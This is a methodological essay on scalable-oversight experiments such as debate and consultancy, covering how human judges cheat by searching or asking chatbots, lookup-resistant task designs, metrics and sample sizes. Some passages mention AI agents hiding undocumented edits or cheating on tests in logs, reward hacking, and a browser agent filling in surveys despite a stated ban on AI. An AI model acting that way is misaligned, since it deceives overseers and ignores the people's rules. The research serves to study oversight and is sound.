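A **supervised room** solves this problem. Style and Jerit (2020) report that in randomised comparisons, people look up more answers when they respond online than when an interviewer is present. DeBell describes one such experiment, in which 11% of online participants admitted browsing the web, compared with 1% of those in a laboratory. However, researchers using a supervised room can recruit only people who live nearby and can attend at a set time. This is a serious limitation for experiments lasting several weeks, but less so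 for an hour-long debate. Live video is a compromise, although a camera pointed at a judge's face may not show a phone on the desk.

### How often paid workers use chatbots

Judges can also break the rules by asking a chatbot, and may then be reporting another model's opinion. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West gave the first widely cited estimate of this kind of use in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They used keystrokes and a program that recognises AI-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers had used a language model for a summarising task. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), about 30% of workers used one when the instructions did not mention AI. That rate fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and made using them harder, for example by blocking copying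 and pasting.

Newer estimates vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on MTurk and Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. They flagged 84% of participants on MTurk and 8% on Prolific for pasting in outside text or admitting to using AI. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, examined keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants and found that about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter them.

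*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides much more direct evidence. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and the rate did not rise over time. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

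| Source | Platform and task | Evidence | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, summarising | Keystrokes and writing style | 33–46% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, short survey | Pasting and confessions | 84% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, short survey | Pasting and confessions | 8% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, written answers | Pasting and keystrokes | 9% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, all kinds of study | ChatGPT histories | 1% |

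The task matters as well as the platform. Summarising a text is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, whereas many of the studies in the largest dataset probably gave workers little reason to ask for help. The 1% figure excludes other AI services, which most of these workers also used. But it comes from regular ChatGPT users, who probably use AI in studies more than the average worker does.

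AI use in an oversight experiment on Prolific could easily exceed 1%. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid studies, and judging debates is long work that often pays well. Workers also lost no pay for breaking the rules in the 60 cases where the instructions expressly banned AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay.

Detection would be difficult too. Most methods look for pasted or AI-written text, but a judge who moves a slider or picks one of two options writes nothing. About half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal's data included choices, ratings or exact answers, and Prolific's own AI-assistance detector covers only open-ended questions. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 had noticed AI-written ones. These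 researchers had most often recognised the AI-written answers by their style, which a judge's click doesn't have, or by how quickly they arrived.

**Blocking copying and pasting** makes outside help less convenient, and researchers still use it. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of AI assistance in negotiation, blocked both on every task screen. When Xu and Malkin tried this on MTurk, at least 27% of participants still appeared to use AI, 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions, and 14% seem to have disabled the code that tracked them. On Prolific, asking people not to use AI was associated with a drop in use from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group, this could be chance.

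AI agents that complete a whole study by themselves are still rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study in which researchers suspected automation in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, and in 16% of responses from MTurk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, which outside researchers cannot examine.

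### When searching means reading AI output

Recchia and colleagues allowed web search but banned generative AI. Such a rule is simple only when search results are just links. When an AI-written answer appears above the links, a judge who types a permitted query can read it before having a chance to avoid it.

Researchers could interpret the rule as a ban on opening a chatbot, but then the judge may still get a complete AI-written answer from the results page. Or they could ban all AI-written text, but judges cannot forget what they have already read on the screen, and they often cannot tell whether a person wrote the linked pages. A judge who uses Google to check a claim by Google's Gemini may also read an answer by another version of Gemini. If both versions make the same mistake, the judge will take the second answer for independent confirmation.

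Browsers with AI agents make the distinction even harder to draw. Rilla and colleagues mention Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which have agents built in, and Xu and Malkin tested similar agents from Google and Anthropic that work inside Chrome. These agents can read the question directly from the page, so the judge doesn't need to copy it.

Some agents obey a ban if they can see it. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three agents to fill in a survey that included a request not to use AI. Claude and Gemini refused all 30 times, while Perplexity completed 7 of its 30 attempts. Without that request, Claude completed 17 of 30. A ban therefore works better on the page with the question than in an email that only the judge reads, though it stops only the agents that comply.

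Researchers who want to allow searching but not AI have to specify which tools judges may use. They can build a search box into the experiment that returns only links, much as the New York University team built in Bing, and log the queries. Or they can let judges use an ordinary search engine and record whether an AI-written answer appeared and whether the judge opened any links. The first option gives a cleaner comparison with a judge who has no AI help, and the second is closer to how people now search. Without either precaution, nobody can tell afterward whether judges in a search-only group researched the question or read a second model's answer to it.

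### When one group breaks the rules more than another

If some judges break a ban on searching, this distorts the comparison between groups only a little when equal numbers cheat in every group, but more when the numbers differ. In the earlier example, a protocol raises accuracy from 50% to 70% without search and from 77% to 85% with it. Suppose that some judges in the groups without search use it in secret.

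| Who searches in secret | Without the protocol | With the protocol | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50.0% | 70.0% | 20.0 points |
| 20% of both groups | 55.4% | 73.0% | 17.6 points |
| 30% without, 10% with | 58.1% | 71.5% | 13.4 points |
| 10% without, 30% with | 52.7% | 74.5% | 21.8 points |

With a worthless protocol, the pattern in the last row would still produce a gain of 5.4 points.

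It is hard to predict whether judges with a model or judges without one will cheat more. Unaided judges have nobody to ask, and Smith and colleagues found that permission to search raised scores most on the questions that people were least likely to answer correctly from memory. But judges with a model spend longer on each question, and the model gives them claims to check and terms to search for. Researchers can only find out by measuring rule-breaking in each group separately.

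Simulations of AI use in surveys also differ on whether it shrinks or inflates measured effects. Asher and colleagues calculate that undetected cheating at the level they observed could shrink measured effects by 10%. Sehgal and colleagues cite another simulation, in which a smaller amount of AI use inflated an effect by 2.3 percentage points.

### Why removing high scorers makes things worse

Dropping participants whose scores look too good, as Bowman and colleagues did with two of their judges, can remove more honest people than cheats. In the national survey by Smith and colleagues, 46% of the people who looked up the catch question answered all four knowledge questions correctly, but so did 28% of everyone else. Since only 11% had looked it up, dropping everyone with full marks would have removed about five apparently honest people for each cheat and left in more than half of the cheats.

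High scores are also an unreliable sign of outside help because people who use it do not always score higher. The people whom Asher and colleagues flagged outscored the rest by as much as 1.5 standard deviations. But those whom Xu and Malkin flagged did worse on a simple comprehension question (67% against 91%), and in one of Clifford and Jerit's samples, people who admitted looking up answers scored lower than those who did not.

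In an oversight experiment, excluding judges for suspiciously high scores would also tend to remove more of those who worked alone, because a very high score from a judge who had the model's help looks like success. Suppose five honest judges without help score 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. Removing the best one lowers their average from 50% to 47.5%, so the protocol appears to gain 2.5 points even though the assisted judges' scores haven't changed.

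Even removing proven cheats can distort a comparison. Munzert and colleagues found that people who knew less were more likely to look things up. If more unaided judges than assisted judges cheat and the researchers exclude them all, the remaining unaided judges will be unusually well informed, and the protocol will look less useful than it is. Researchers could instead keep these judges and rescore only the answers they demonstrably looked up. Munzert and colleagues marked such answers as wrong. On a question with two options, half credit would be fairer, because an honest judge who did not know the answer would have guessed right half the time.

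## Which tasks can a search engine not answer for the judge?

No practical ban stops every judge from searching, so researchers also look for tasks where searching would not help. For these tasks, the judge must be unable to look up the answer, but the overseen model must still have knowledge or skill that the judge lacks. A task can easily meet the first condition but not the second. For example, nobody can look up the result of a coin toss sealed in an envelope, but a model that has seen inside the envelope has no skill for a judge to oversee.

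### A story the judge has not read

Most debate experiments with human judges have hidden a text from the judges. Michael and colleagues had 19 New York University employees, 12 of them from the university's student debate team, debate questions about science-fiction stories and judge the debates. They took the questions from QuALITY, a reading dataset that Bowman and colleagues also used, and kept only those that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and everybody got right with unlimited time. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge hardly helped. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

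Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that a stand-in judge model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one paid judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The researchers also ran the experiment with AI judges.

| Judges | Who argued | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
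| People (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the arguers were skilled, debate beat consultancy by 10 points in both studies, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. The second row is an exception because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate.

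These judges could probably have found the stories online. The texts are out of copyright and free on Project Gutenberg, and debaters backed their claims with exact quotations, which are easy to search for. Khan and colleagues write that judges are "not allowed access" to the text, and the New York University group has said elsewhere that using these stories meant blocking internet access. But neither paper mentions telling judges not to search or using software to stop them. Judges in the first experiment could log in whenever they liked, and in one published debate the judge apologises for a mistake made the week before.

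The results suggest that few judges looked up the stories. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, which would be unlikely if most judges had read the text. In the second experiment, 74% of judges' mistakes in consultancy happened because they failed to get the decisive passage from the consultant. Both teams paid judges by the hour, so judges earned nothing extra for being right. However, Khan and colleagues dropped the quarter of trainee judges who agreed least with the others, so anyone who secretly read the stories would have been more likely to be kept.

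The effort of reading also protected the experiments, because the researchers had chosen long stories and questions that skimming does not answer. That protection has since disappeared, because a judge who finds the story can now paste it into a chatbot. When Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge the full text, it answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 76% when it judged debates without the text. Kenton and colleagues also found that every AI judge they tested, even the weakest, did best when given the source text. So a judge who obtains the text gains more from it than from the debate.

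### A missing document is not a missing skill

Kenton and colleagues objected that a missing text is only one kind of gap a judge can have, and hiding the story perfectly does not answer that objection. A judge without the document needs somebody to find the right passage in it, but a judge who lacks a skill, such as following a proof, may be unable to solve a problem even with all of it on screen.

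Finding passages seems to account for much of debate's success on these stories. Khan and colleagues showed an AI judge only the debaters' quotations, only their arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with the arguments alone. Extra rounds of debate did not help it. Kenton and colleagues infer that the quotation checker may matter more than the argumentation. They also infer that debaters may gain little on this task from pointing out flaws in each other's answers, which is what debate is supposed to add. Human judges seem to have worked similarly. Of the 21 judges, 16 completed a questionnaire, and 81% of those 16 said they relied mostly on quotations.

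Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues in which judges could read the story for 90 seconds. Debate did not significantly improve accuracy in these experiments. Judges may have learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, but the debates were also shorter and judges could not ask questions, which may have contributed to the result.

There are still good reasons to hide a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues point out that someone supervising a far more knowledgeable system is in the same position as a judge who cannot read the text. Khan and colleagues also had a practical reason. Their models argued badly for wrong answers to exam and mathematics questions and often conceded, whereas a long story usually contains a few lines that make a wrong answer look right.

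Kenton and colleagues ran the same protocols on nine tasks to find out how much the results depend on the missing document. They hid an article from the judge in three tasks and nothing in the other six. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strengths judged. When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than unaided.

On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly as a judge (p = 0.037) and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, which was probably too weak to follow the arguments. It also lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge.

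The same team also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong, which give a rough idea of what a search engine could have fixed. Twelve came from a logic task in which each question includes all the facts needed to answer it, for example that Fae is a cat. The judge made a logical error in 11 of these, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Six of these 12 depended on an ambiguous question, and one of the 12 could not have been settled without outside information. So a lack of outside information was clearly the problem in only one of the 24 debates, although human judges might fail for different reasons.

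### Tasks with nothing hidden

Newer models have produced better results for debate when the judge sees everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model write a program or solve a visual puzzle, then asked a weaker model whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the strong model defended its own solution. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic, deciding for itself whether the solution was correct and arguing for that view.

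The 976 programming problems came from a dataset of contest problems. The 120 puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples of patterned grids and apply it to a new grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 13%.

The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance at identifying correct solutions and at identifying wrong ones. A judge who accepts everything scores badly, even if most solutions are correct. Debate improved the score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. The improvement came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

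For example, one programming problem required a tree (a branching structure of connected points) in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The program was supposed to reject impossible totals, but its test was too lenient. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that with three points the total must be at least five, so the program would wrongly accept a total of three. The judge worked out the minimum independently, traced the example through the code and rejected the program.

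The judge checked a decisive claim here without any outside source. Self-contained problems have the advantage that a judge can check claims about them even when offline.

The judge also has to check the claims. In another example, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that listed a special rule for zero, which the code did not contain, and rejected the objection. In the two pairs that did not benefit from debate, judges checked claims much less often after a critic had spoken. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

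Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and one of the 14-point gains shrank to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. All the judges were also AI models, and people with a browser might behave very differently. For example, contest problems often have working solutions online, so a person could run one alongside the model's program and compare the results. This wouldn't work for a new puzzle until somebody published a solution.

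Researchers can also create a difference in skill by making the judge worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened an AI judge and found that letting the first debater reply to its critic helped this judge more than the normal one. With the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge without it. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, but they did not train their debaters. If weaker judges generally need more of the debate, searching could make a protocol's later rounds look useless by leaving the judge better informed.

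### Questions that were "Google-proof" in 2023

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of multiple-choice science questions that an expert can answer but a determined searcher usually cannot. In his 2023 talk, Bowman presented it as a harder test for debate, for situations in which "smart, careful, well-resourced judges still need to rely on the debaters".

People with doctoral-level training in biology, chemistry or physics wrote the questions. Another person from the same subfield then checked that each question was answerable. A person from a different scientific field had tens of minutes to try answering it with Google, to check that it was hard to look up. According to Bowman, the questions generally combine difficult concepts with "tradecraft that isn't generally written down".

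The accuracy figures usually quoted for GPQA are 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts, who spent more than 30 minutes per question on the web. Guessing among the four options gives 25%. If 95% of the answers the non-experts found were correct and they guessed on the rest, they found answers to about 13% of the questions. By the same calculation, the search-only group in the study by Recchia and colleagues found answers to about half of its altered legal, medical and Lojban questions. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed, but it suggests that testing questions on real searchers is a much better way to get questions that search can't answer than rewording existing ones.

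The experts disagreed with the answer key about a third of the time, so either they or the key must often be wrong. A judge who scored 65% would have matched the experts but still missed many of the marked answers.

When GPQA appeared, the available models were too weak to make it very useful in debate experiments. Bowman reported that GPT-4 scored 39% with a search tool. Khan and colleagues put its score below 40% without one, and when they tried debate on these questions, the debaters did not know enough to build a persuasive case. Bowman expected full demonstrations would have to wait for better models.

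Elasky and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that both frontier models and models that anyone can download now succeed at tasks including graduate-level science reasoning. They looked for difficult tasks with reliable answers, but most of the benchmarks they surveyed were either too easy for current models or badly labelled.

GPQA becomes less useful as a sandwiching task once a model does better than the experts, because researchers can then check the model's answers only against the answer key, not against expert judgment. In open consultancy, a judge can then beat the experts just by agreeing with the model.

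Debate and ordinary consultancy still work after this change because the researchers assign the answers. The gap between a non-expert judge and the model is also larger than before. But the judge must not have access to another model of the same kind. In 2023, a non-expert using Google mostly found web pages to read, but the AI-written answers that now appear above search results may come from a model that can solve these questions. The 34% figure reflects search in 2023, so it probably understates what a judge with a browser could achieve now.

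### Invented facts, new questions and computer programs

A search engine can't answer questions about invented subject matter if nobody has written about it. For example, searching for Fae the cat, who appears in the logic task that Kenton and colleagues used, would not help a judge. But a judge can look up an invention that people have documented, such as the constructed language Lojban.

The hidden-story design would also improve if researchers wrote a new story for each experiment, because a judge could not find its quotations by searching. The judge would still lack a document rather than a skill, however, and the answer would have to appear only in that story. BoolQ, one of the tasks in which Kenton and colleagues hid an article, asks about facts from Wikipedia. The researchers suspect that models often know these facts without reading the article, and a person with a browser could easily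 find them too.

Inventing a task can make it unrealistic in other ways. Kenton and colleagues produced wrong answers for the logic task by swapping "is" with "is not" in correct chains of reasoning. This is easy and leaves no doubt about which answers are correct, but a model that is honestly mistaken or lying well would probably make errors that are harder to spot.

**New questions** have no answer key on the web for a while, though a judge can still find the knowledge needed to work out the answer. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of their work, Elasky and colleagues describe a different problem with new questions. Models often reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through steps that made no sense, and they still did so when the team tried to rule out memorised answers by using olympiad problems released in the previous few months.

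In a debate, a critic may correctly show that a step is nonsense even though the final answer is right, and a judge persuaded by the criticism will then give the wrong verdict. A question is therefore useful only if exposing a false claim counts against the answer. The researchers now favour mathematics problems with a marking scheme, so that a judge can assess each step separately.

**Questions about a program's behaviour** are hard to answer by searching but can be easy to answer by running the program. The New York University pilots included questions about what a short function would output. No web page lists that output, but a judge could paste the function into a free online interpreter and get the answer in seconds. Experimenters therefore need to ban running code as well as searching.

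Michael and colleagues expect debates about programs to *require* interpreters, because running code is the natural way to check a claim about it. Researchers can allow interpreters more safely if they ask whether a program works for every valid input, as Elasky and colleagues did. Each run then checks only one input, so the judge still needs to know which input to try. In the tree problem, a judge with an interpreter but no critic might have run the sample cases and accepted the faulty program with even more confidence.

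### Long tasks with no single answer

Judges also cannot use a search engine to find out whether a research plan that a model has just written is any good. Many researchers most want to oversee long, open-ended work of this kind. An experiment might contain a hidden confounding factor, or a report might contradict itself between sections, and no web page would mention the flaw.

Nobody has an answer key for work like research plans either. Elasky and colleagues chose programs and puzzles for their first experiments because they could check the verdicts automatically. If they had started with research plans, they would have needed experts to assess each one before they could tell whether debate made the judges more accurate or just more confident.

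One compromise is to break the work into smaller items that a judge can mark separately, such as whether the plan includes a suitable control group. This makes scoring more reliable, but it partly brings back the lookup problem, because a judge who cannot search for the quality of an entire plan might well find a page on what control group a particular kind of experiment needs.

Logs of an AI agent's actions may be a better compromise. An agent working on software produces a long log, and each log is new. Elasky and colleagues propose using a critic to help a judge find undocumented edits, attempts to cheat on a test or efforts to cover them up. If researchers plant the misconduct themselves, they know what the judge should find. Elasky and colleagues have not yet reported results from such an experiment.

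### How resistance wears off

The answers to even a well-designed question set become easier to look up over time, partly because researchers publish their data, which lets others check and reuse the work. Michael and colleagues released their debates for others to train models on, and a transcript in their paper marks the judge's final verdict as correct. Khan and colleagues shared their code and promised to release the full responses to their judges' questionnaire. A judge in a later experiment who searches for the same question may find the answer on a page about the earlier experiment, without having to find the story.

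Search tools also improve. A tool that matches questions by meaning instead of wording could find the originals of the exam questions that Recchia and colleagues reworded, even if nobody posts anything new. A search tool that can reason may also answer questions whose answers aren't on any web page.

AI models that judge or argue have the same weakness. Michael and colleagues warn that GPT-4's training data probably includes their stories, so an AI judge might answer from a memorized plot instead of relying on the debate. Khan and colleagues tested for this by asking AI judges the questions without any arguments. The judges scored 48%, about what guessing would give, which suggests that memorization was not helping. This result applies only to the models tested, so researchers would need to repeat the check for each new judge.

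Giving a model a browser also creates a problem called search-time contamination, in which the model finds a test's answers online while taking the test. Ordinary contamination happens earlier, when the model sees the answers during training. Search-time contamination can occur even if the model isn't trying to cheat, because a search for an unusual phrase from the question may return a copy of the dataset as the best match.

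In an oversight experiment, if the overseen model finds the dataset's answer key online, researchers might mistake the answers it looked up for the expert knowledge they want to oversee. An AI judge with a search tool could find the same page and reach the right verdict without weighing the arguments. Blocking the websites that host the dataset would help only until somebody copied it elsewhere.

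### The designs compared

Self-contained problems come closest to meeting both conditions, because the judge can check claims but lacks the skill to find the answer. However, almost all the evidence for them comes from AI judges. The best results with human judges come from tasks about a story hidden from the judge, and these stories are also the easiest to look up.

| Design | What blocks lookup | What the judge lacks | How the block fails |
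|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden published story | A rule, and the effort of reading | A document | The judge searches for a quotation, then reads the text or gives it to a chatbot |
| Hidden story written for the experiment | No copy exists online | A document | Researchers publish or reuse the story |
| Reworded exam questions | The original no longer turns up in a search | Specialist knowledge | The judge looks up the underlying rule or fact |
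| GPQA | Experts' unwritten knowledge | Specialist knowledge and skill | Answers spread online, or an AI search tool solves the question |
| Invented facts with a logic question | Nobody has written about them | Reasoning skill | The judge asks another AI model |
| Output of a short program | No page lists it | Programming skill | The judge runs the code |
| Correctness of a program or puzzle solution | The judge has to evaluate a new solution | Problem-solving skill | Someone posts a correct solution that the judge can compare |
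| Newly released mathematics problems | Few people have posted solutions yet | Mathematical skill | Solutions appear within months |
| Long, open-ended work | No page assesses it | Time, knowledge and skill | The judge looks up separate parts, or researchers cannot establish the right verdict |

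## How can one experiment separate searching from evaluating?

Researchers can measure how much searching contributes instead of trying to prevent it, since neither a ban nor a clever choice of task reliably stops judges from looking up answers. To do this, they vary web access and the protocol independently, randomly assigning judges to four groups that get only the web, only the protocol, both, or neither.

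### Four groups and a reference score

Researchers also ask the model the same questions to learn how often it is right by itself. The table uses the percentages from the earlier worked example and a model that is right 75% of the time.

| Question | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the protocol help judges who cannot search? | Protocol only, minus neither | 70 − 50 = 20 points |
| Does the protocol help judges who can search? | Both, minus web only | 85 − 77 = 8 points |
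| How much can judges find by themselves? | Web only, minus neither | 77 − 50 = 27 points |
| Does web access change how much the protocol helps? | Protocol's gain without the web, minus its gain with the web | 20 − 8 = 12 points |
| Do judges beat someone who always agrees with the model? | Both, minus the model alone | 85 − 75 = 10 points |

Readers cannot answer any of these questions from the 35-point gap between judges with both and judges with neither. The comparison with the model matters most in open consultancy. In debate, it shows whether holding the debate gives better answers than asking the model.

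*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) crossed two conditions in a study of image questions, varying how long people saw a picture and whether they read the question beforehand. Reading the question first raised accuracy by 5.2 points when people could look for as long as they liked, but by only 1.8 points when the picture disappeared after 80 milliseconds. An experiment with only one viewing time could not have shown this difference. The conditions also changed how people compared with AI, as 13 of 20 models beat people who got only a glimpse, while six beat people who read the question first and took their time.

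Kang and colleagues prepared 96 versions of their test so that every question appeared under every condition. An oversight study should rotate its questions through the four groups in the same way, because otherwise one group may get easier questions.

Apart from the feature being tested, the conditions should be as similar as possible. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements, either with or without an AI assistant's recommendations. The two groups worked in separate rooms on otherwise identical websites, with a limit of ten minutes per case. When time ran out, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. In an oversight study, this rule would count slow judges as having accepted the model's answer, so it is better to record unfinished answers separately.

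If one time limit covered both reading and searching, judges given a protocol would have less time to search. Researchers can instead give both web groups the same amount of browser time, starting after they finish reading, and also report the total time.

Two more groups are worth adding if the budget allows. The first would have the web and the model's answer but no protocol, to test whether a debate helps more than reading a single answer. The second would have the web and a list of technical terms from the model's output, without its claims or conclusion. If the second group does as well as judges with the full protocol, the protocol may have helped mainly by supplying search terms.

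### Measure findability first

Before the main experiment, researchers should give every question to a separate group of judges who can search the web but never see the model. These searchers should come from the same pool as the main judges and have the same tools, time and pay.

When a question has two options, the searchers' raw score overstates how many of them found an answer, because half of all guesses are right. Suppose 75% of searchers answer a question correctly. If those who find an answer are right 95% of the time and the others guess, about 56% found one, since (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.56. Researchers can check this estimate by asking searchers whether they found an answer or guessed, and on which page they found it.

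Ten searchers per question give only a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Forty would halve that margin. With few searchers, sorting questions into broad bands makes more sense than relying on an exact figure for each.

The main comparison then needs a new search-only group. Suppose searchers have a 77% chance of answering each question correctly, and researchers label a question "hard to find" if no more than six of ten searchers get it right. By chance alone, about 18% of questions will get that label, and the searchers' average score on them will be 56%. If new judges then use a protocol that doesn't help, they will score 77% on these questions and appear to have gained 21 points. A new search-only group would also score 77%, which would show that the protocol had no effect.

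Researchers can now report the protocol's effect separately for each band. The next table compares two invented protocols. One improves judges' evaluation, raising their accuracy from 50% to 70% on questions whose answers they cannot look up. The other only supplies search terms. These raise the share of answers found from 50% to 70% in the middle band and from 90% to 95% in the top band, but they do not help judges find answers in the lowest band.

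| Share of answers found by searching | Search-only score | Gain from better evaluation | Gain from search terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 18 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 73% | 10 points | 9 points |
| 90% | 91% | 2 points | 2 points |

A gain on the questions that searchers could not answer is therefore the most informative. It doesn't prove better evaluation, because the model may have supplied a search term that the searchers lacked. A comparison with the group that gets only the search terms can test for this.

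### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. Judge A accepts every answer. Judge B accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75 of 75 (100%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 25 of 25 (100%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Errors caught | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
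| Acceptance difference | 0 points | 40 points |

The two judges are equally accurate, but Judge A contributes nothing. The **acceptance difference** shows this difference between them. It is the percentage of right answers that a judge accepts minus the percentage of wrong answers they accept. A judge who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores zero.

Researchers should still publish both percentages. A judge who accepts 40% of right answers and no wrong ones also has a difference of 40 points, but rejects far more right answers than Judge B. The better choice depends on whether missing an error is worse than rejecting a right answer.

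Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make the same objection to accuracy. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. With a strong model and a weak judge, OpenTrust would score higher than any real protocol, although it involves no oversight.

An alternative measure, the agent score difference, compares how strongly a judge believes the model when it argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 in the first case and the false answer a probability of 0.6 in the second, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29.

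The agent score difference has an advantage over the acceptance difference because it uses the same question for both arguments. In open consultancy, the questions that a model gets wrong are often harder than the rest, so a judge may do worse on them for reasons unrelated to the model's persuasiveness. But the agent score difference relies on instructing a model to argue for false answers, and the model may be less convincing then than when it is honestly mistaken. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how well current models can simulate dishonesty.

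In their small experiment, with 100 school mathematics questions and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate did best on this measure. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer without help.

Looking up answers also raises the acceptance difference, so judges who never see the model need a score too. They count as accepting the model's answer when they choose the same one on their own. The table uses the earlier two-option example, in which judges can find 60% of the answers and are right 95% of the time when they do. It assumes that whether an answer can be found is unrelated to whether the model is right.

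| Judges with the web | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 77% | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Look up what they can, otherwise agree with the model | 87% | 97% | 43% | 54 points |
| Use a protocol that improves evaluation | 85% | 85% | 15% | 70 points |
| Use a worthless protocol that supplies search terms | 86% | 86% | 14% | 72 points |

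Judges who defer to the model have the highest accuracy, but their acceptance difference equals the search-only group's. Subtracting the search-only group's score therefore removes the apparent benefit of deferring. The benefit of borrowed search terms remains, and here it appears even larger than the benefit of real improvement in evaluation.

The acceptance difference also changes how some published results look. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people were about as accurate with ChatGPT's explanation as with the Wikipedia paragraphs, but the acceptance difference, calculated from the published figures, was 22 points with the explanation and 33 with the paragraphs. People who had both were the most accurate, but their acceptance difference was 30 points, so adding the explanation did not make them better at telling ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones. The groups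 were too small for the gap between 30 and 33 to mean much.

### How many judgments the comparisons need

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction when there is no effect. To compare accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group then needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

judgments. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. For the difference between the two gains, the bracket contains a term for each of the four groups, and the 12-point difference replaces *p*₂ − *p*₁.

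| Comparison | Judgments per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% against 70% | about 90 | 2 | about 180 |
| 77% against 85% | about 370 | 2 | about 740 |
| 20-point gain against 8-point gain | about 415 | 4 | about 1,660 |

The last comparison needs a large sample because it includes random error from all four groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a rule of thumb that testing whether one condition changes the effect of another takes about four times the usual sample. The guidelines also recommend a stricter threshold for new claims, p < 0.005 instead of p < 0.05, which would raise the group sizes to about 150, 630 and 710.

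A team that can collect only 800 judgments has to choose between testing whether the protocol helps judges who can search and running all four groups with 200 judgments each, which would give it only about a 50% chance of detecting the 12-point difference. A nonsignificant result in the four-group study would not show that web access makes no difference.

#### Repeated judges

These figures assume that every judgment is independent, as if each came from a different person on a different question. But a good searcher will do well on many questions, so 48 answers from one person provide less information than 48 answers from 48 people.

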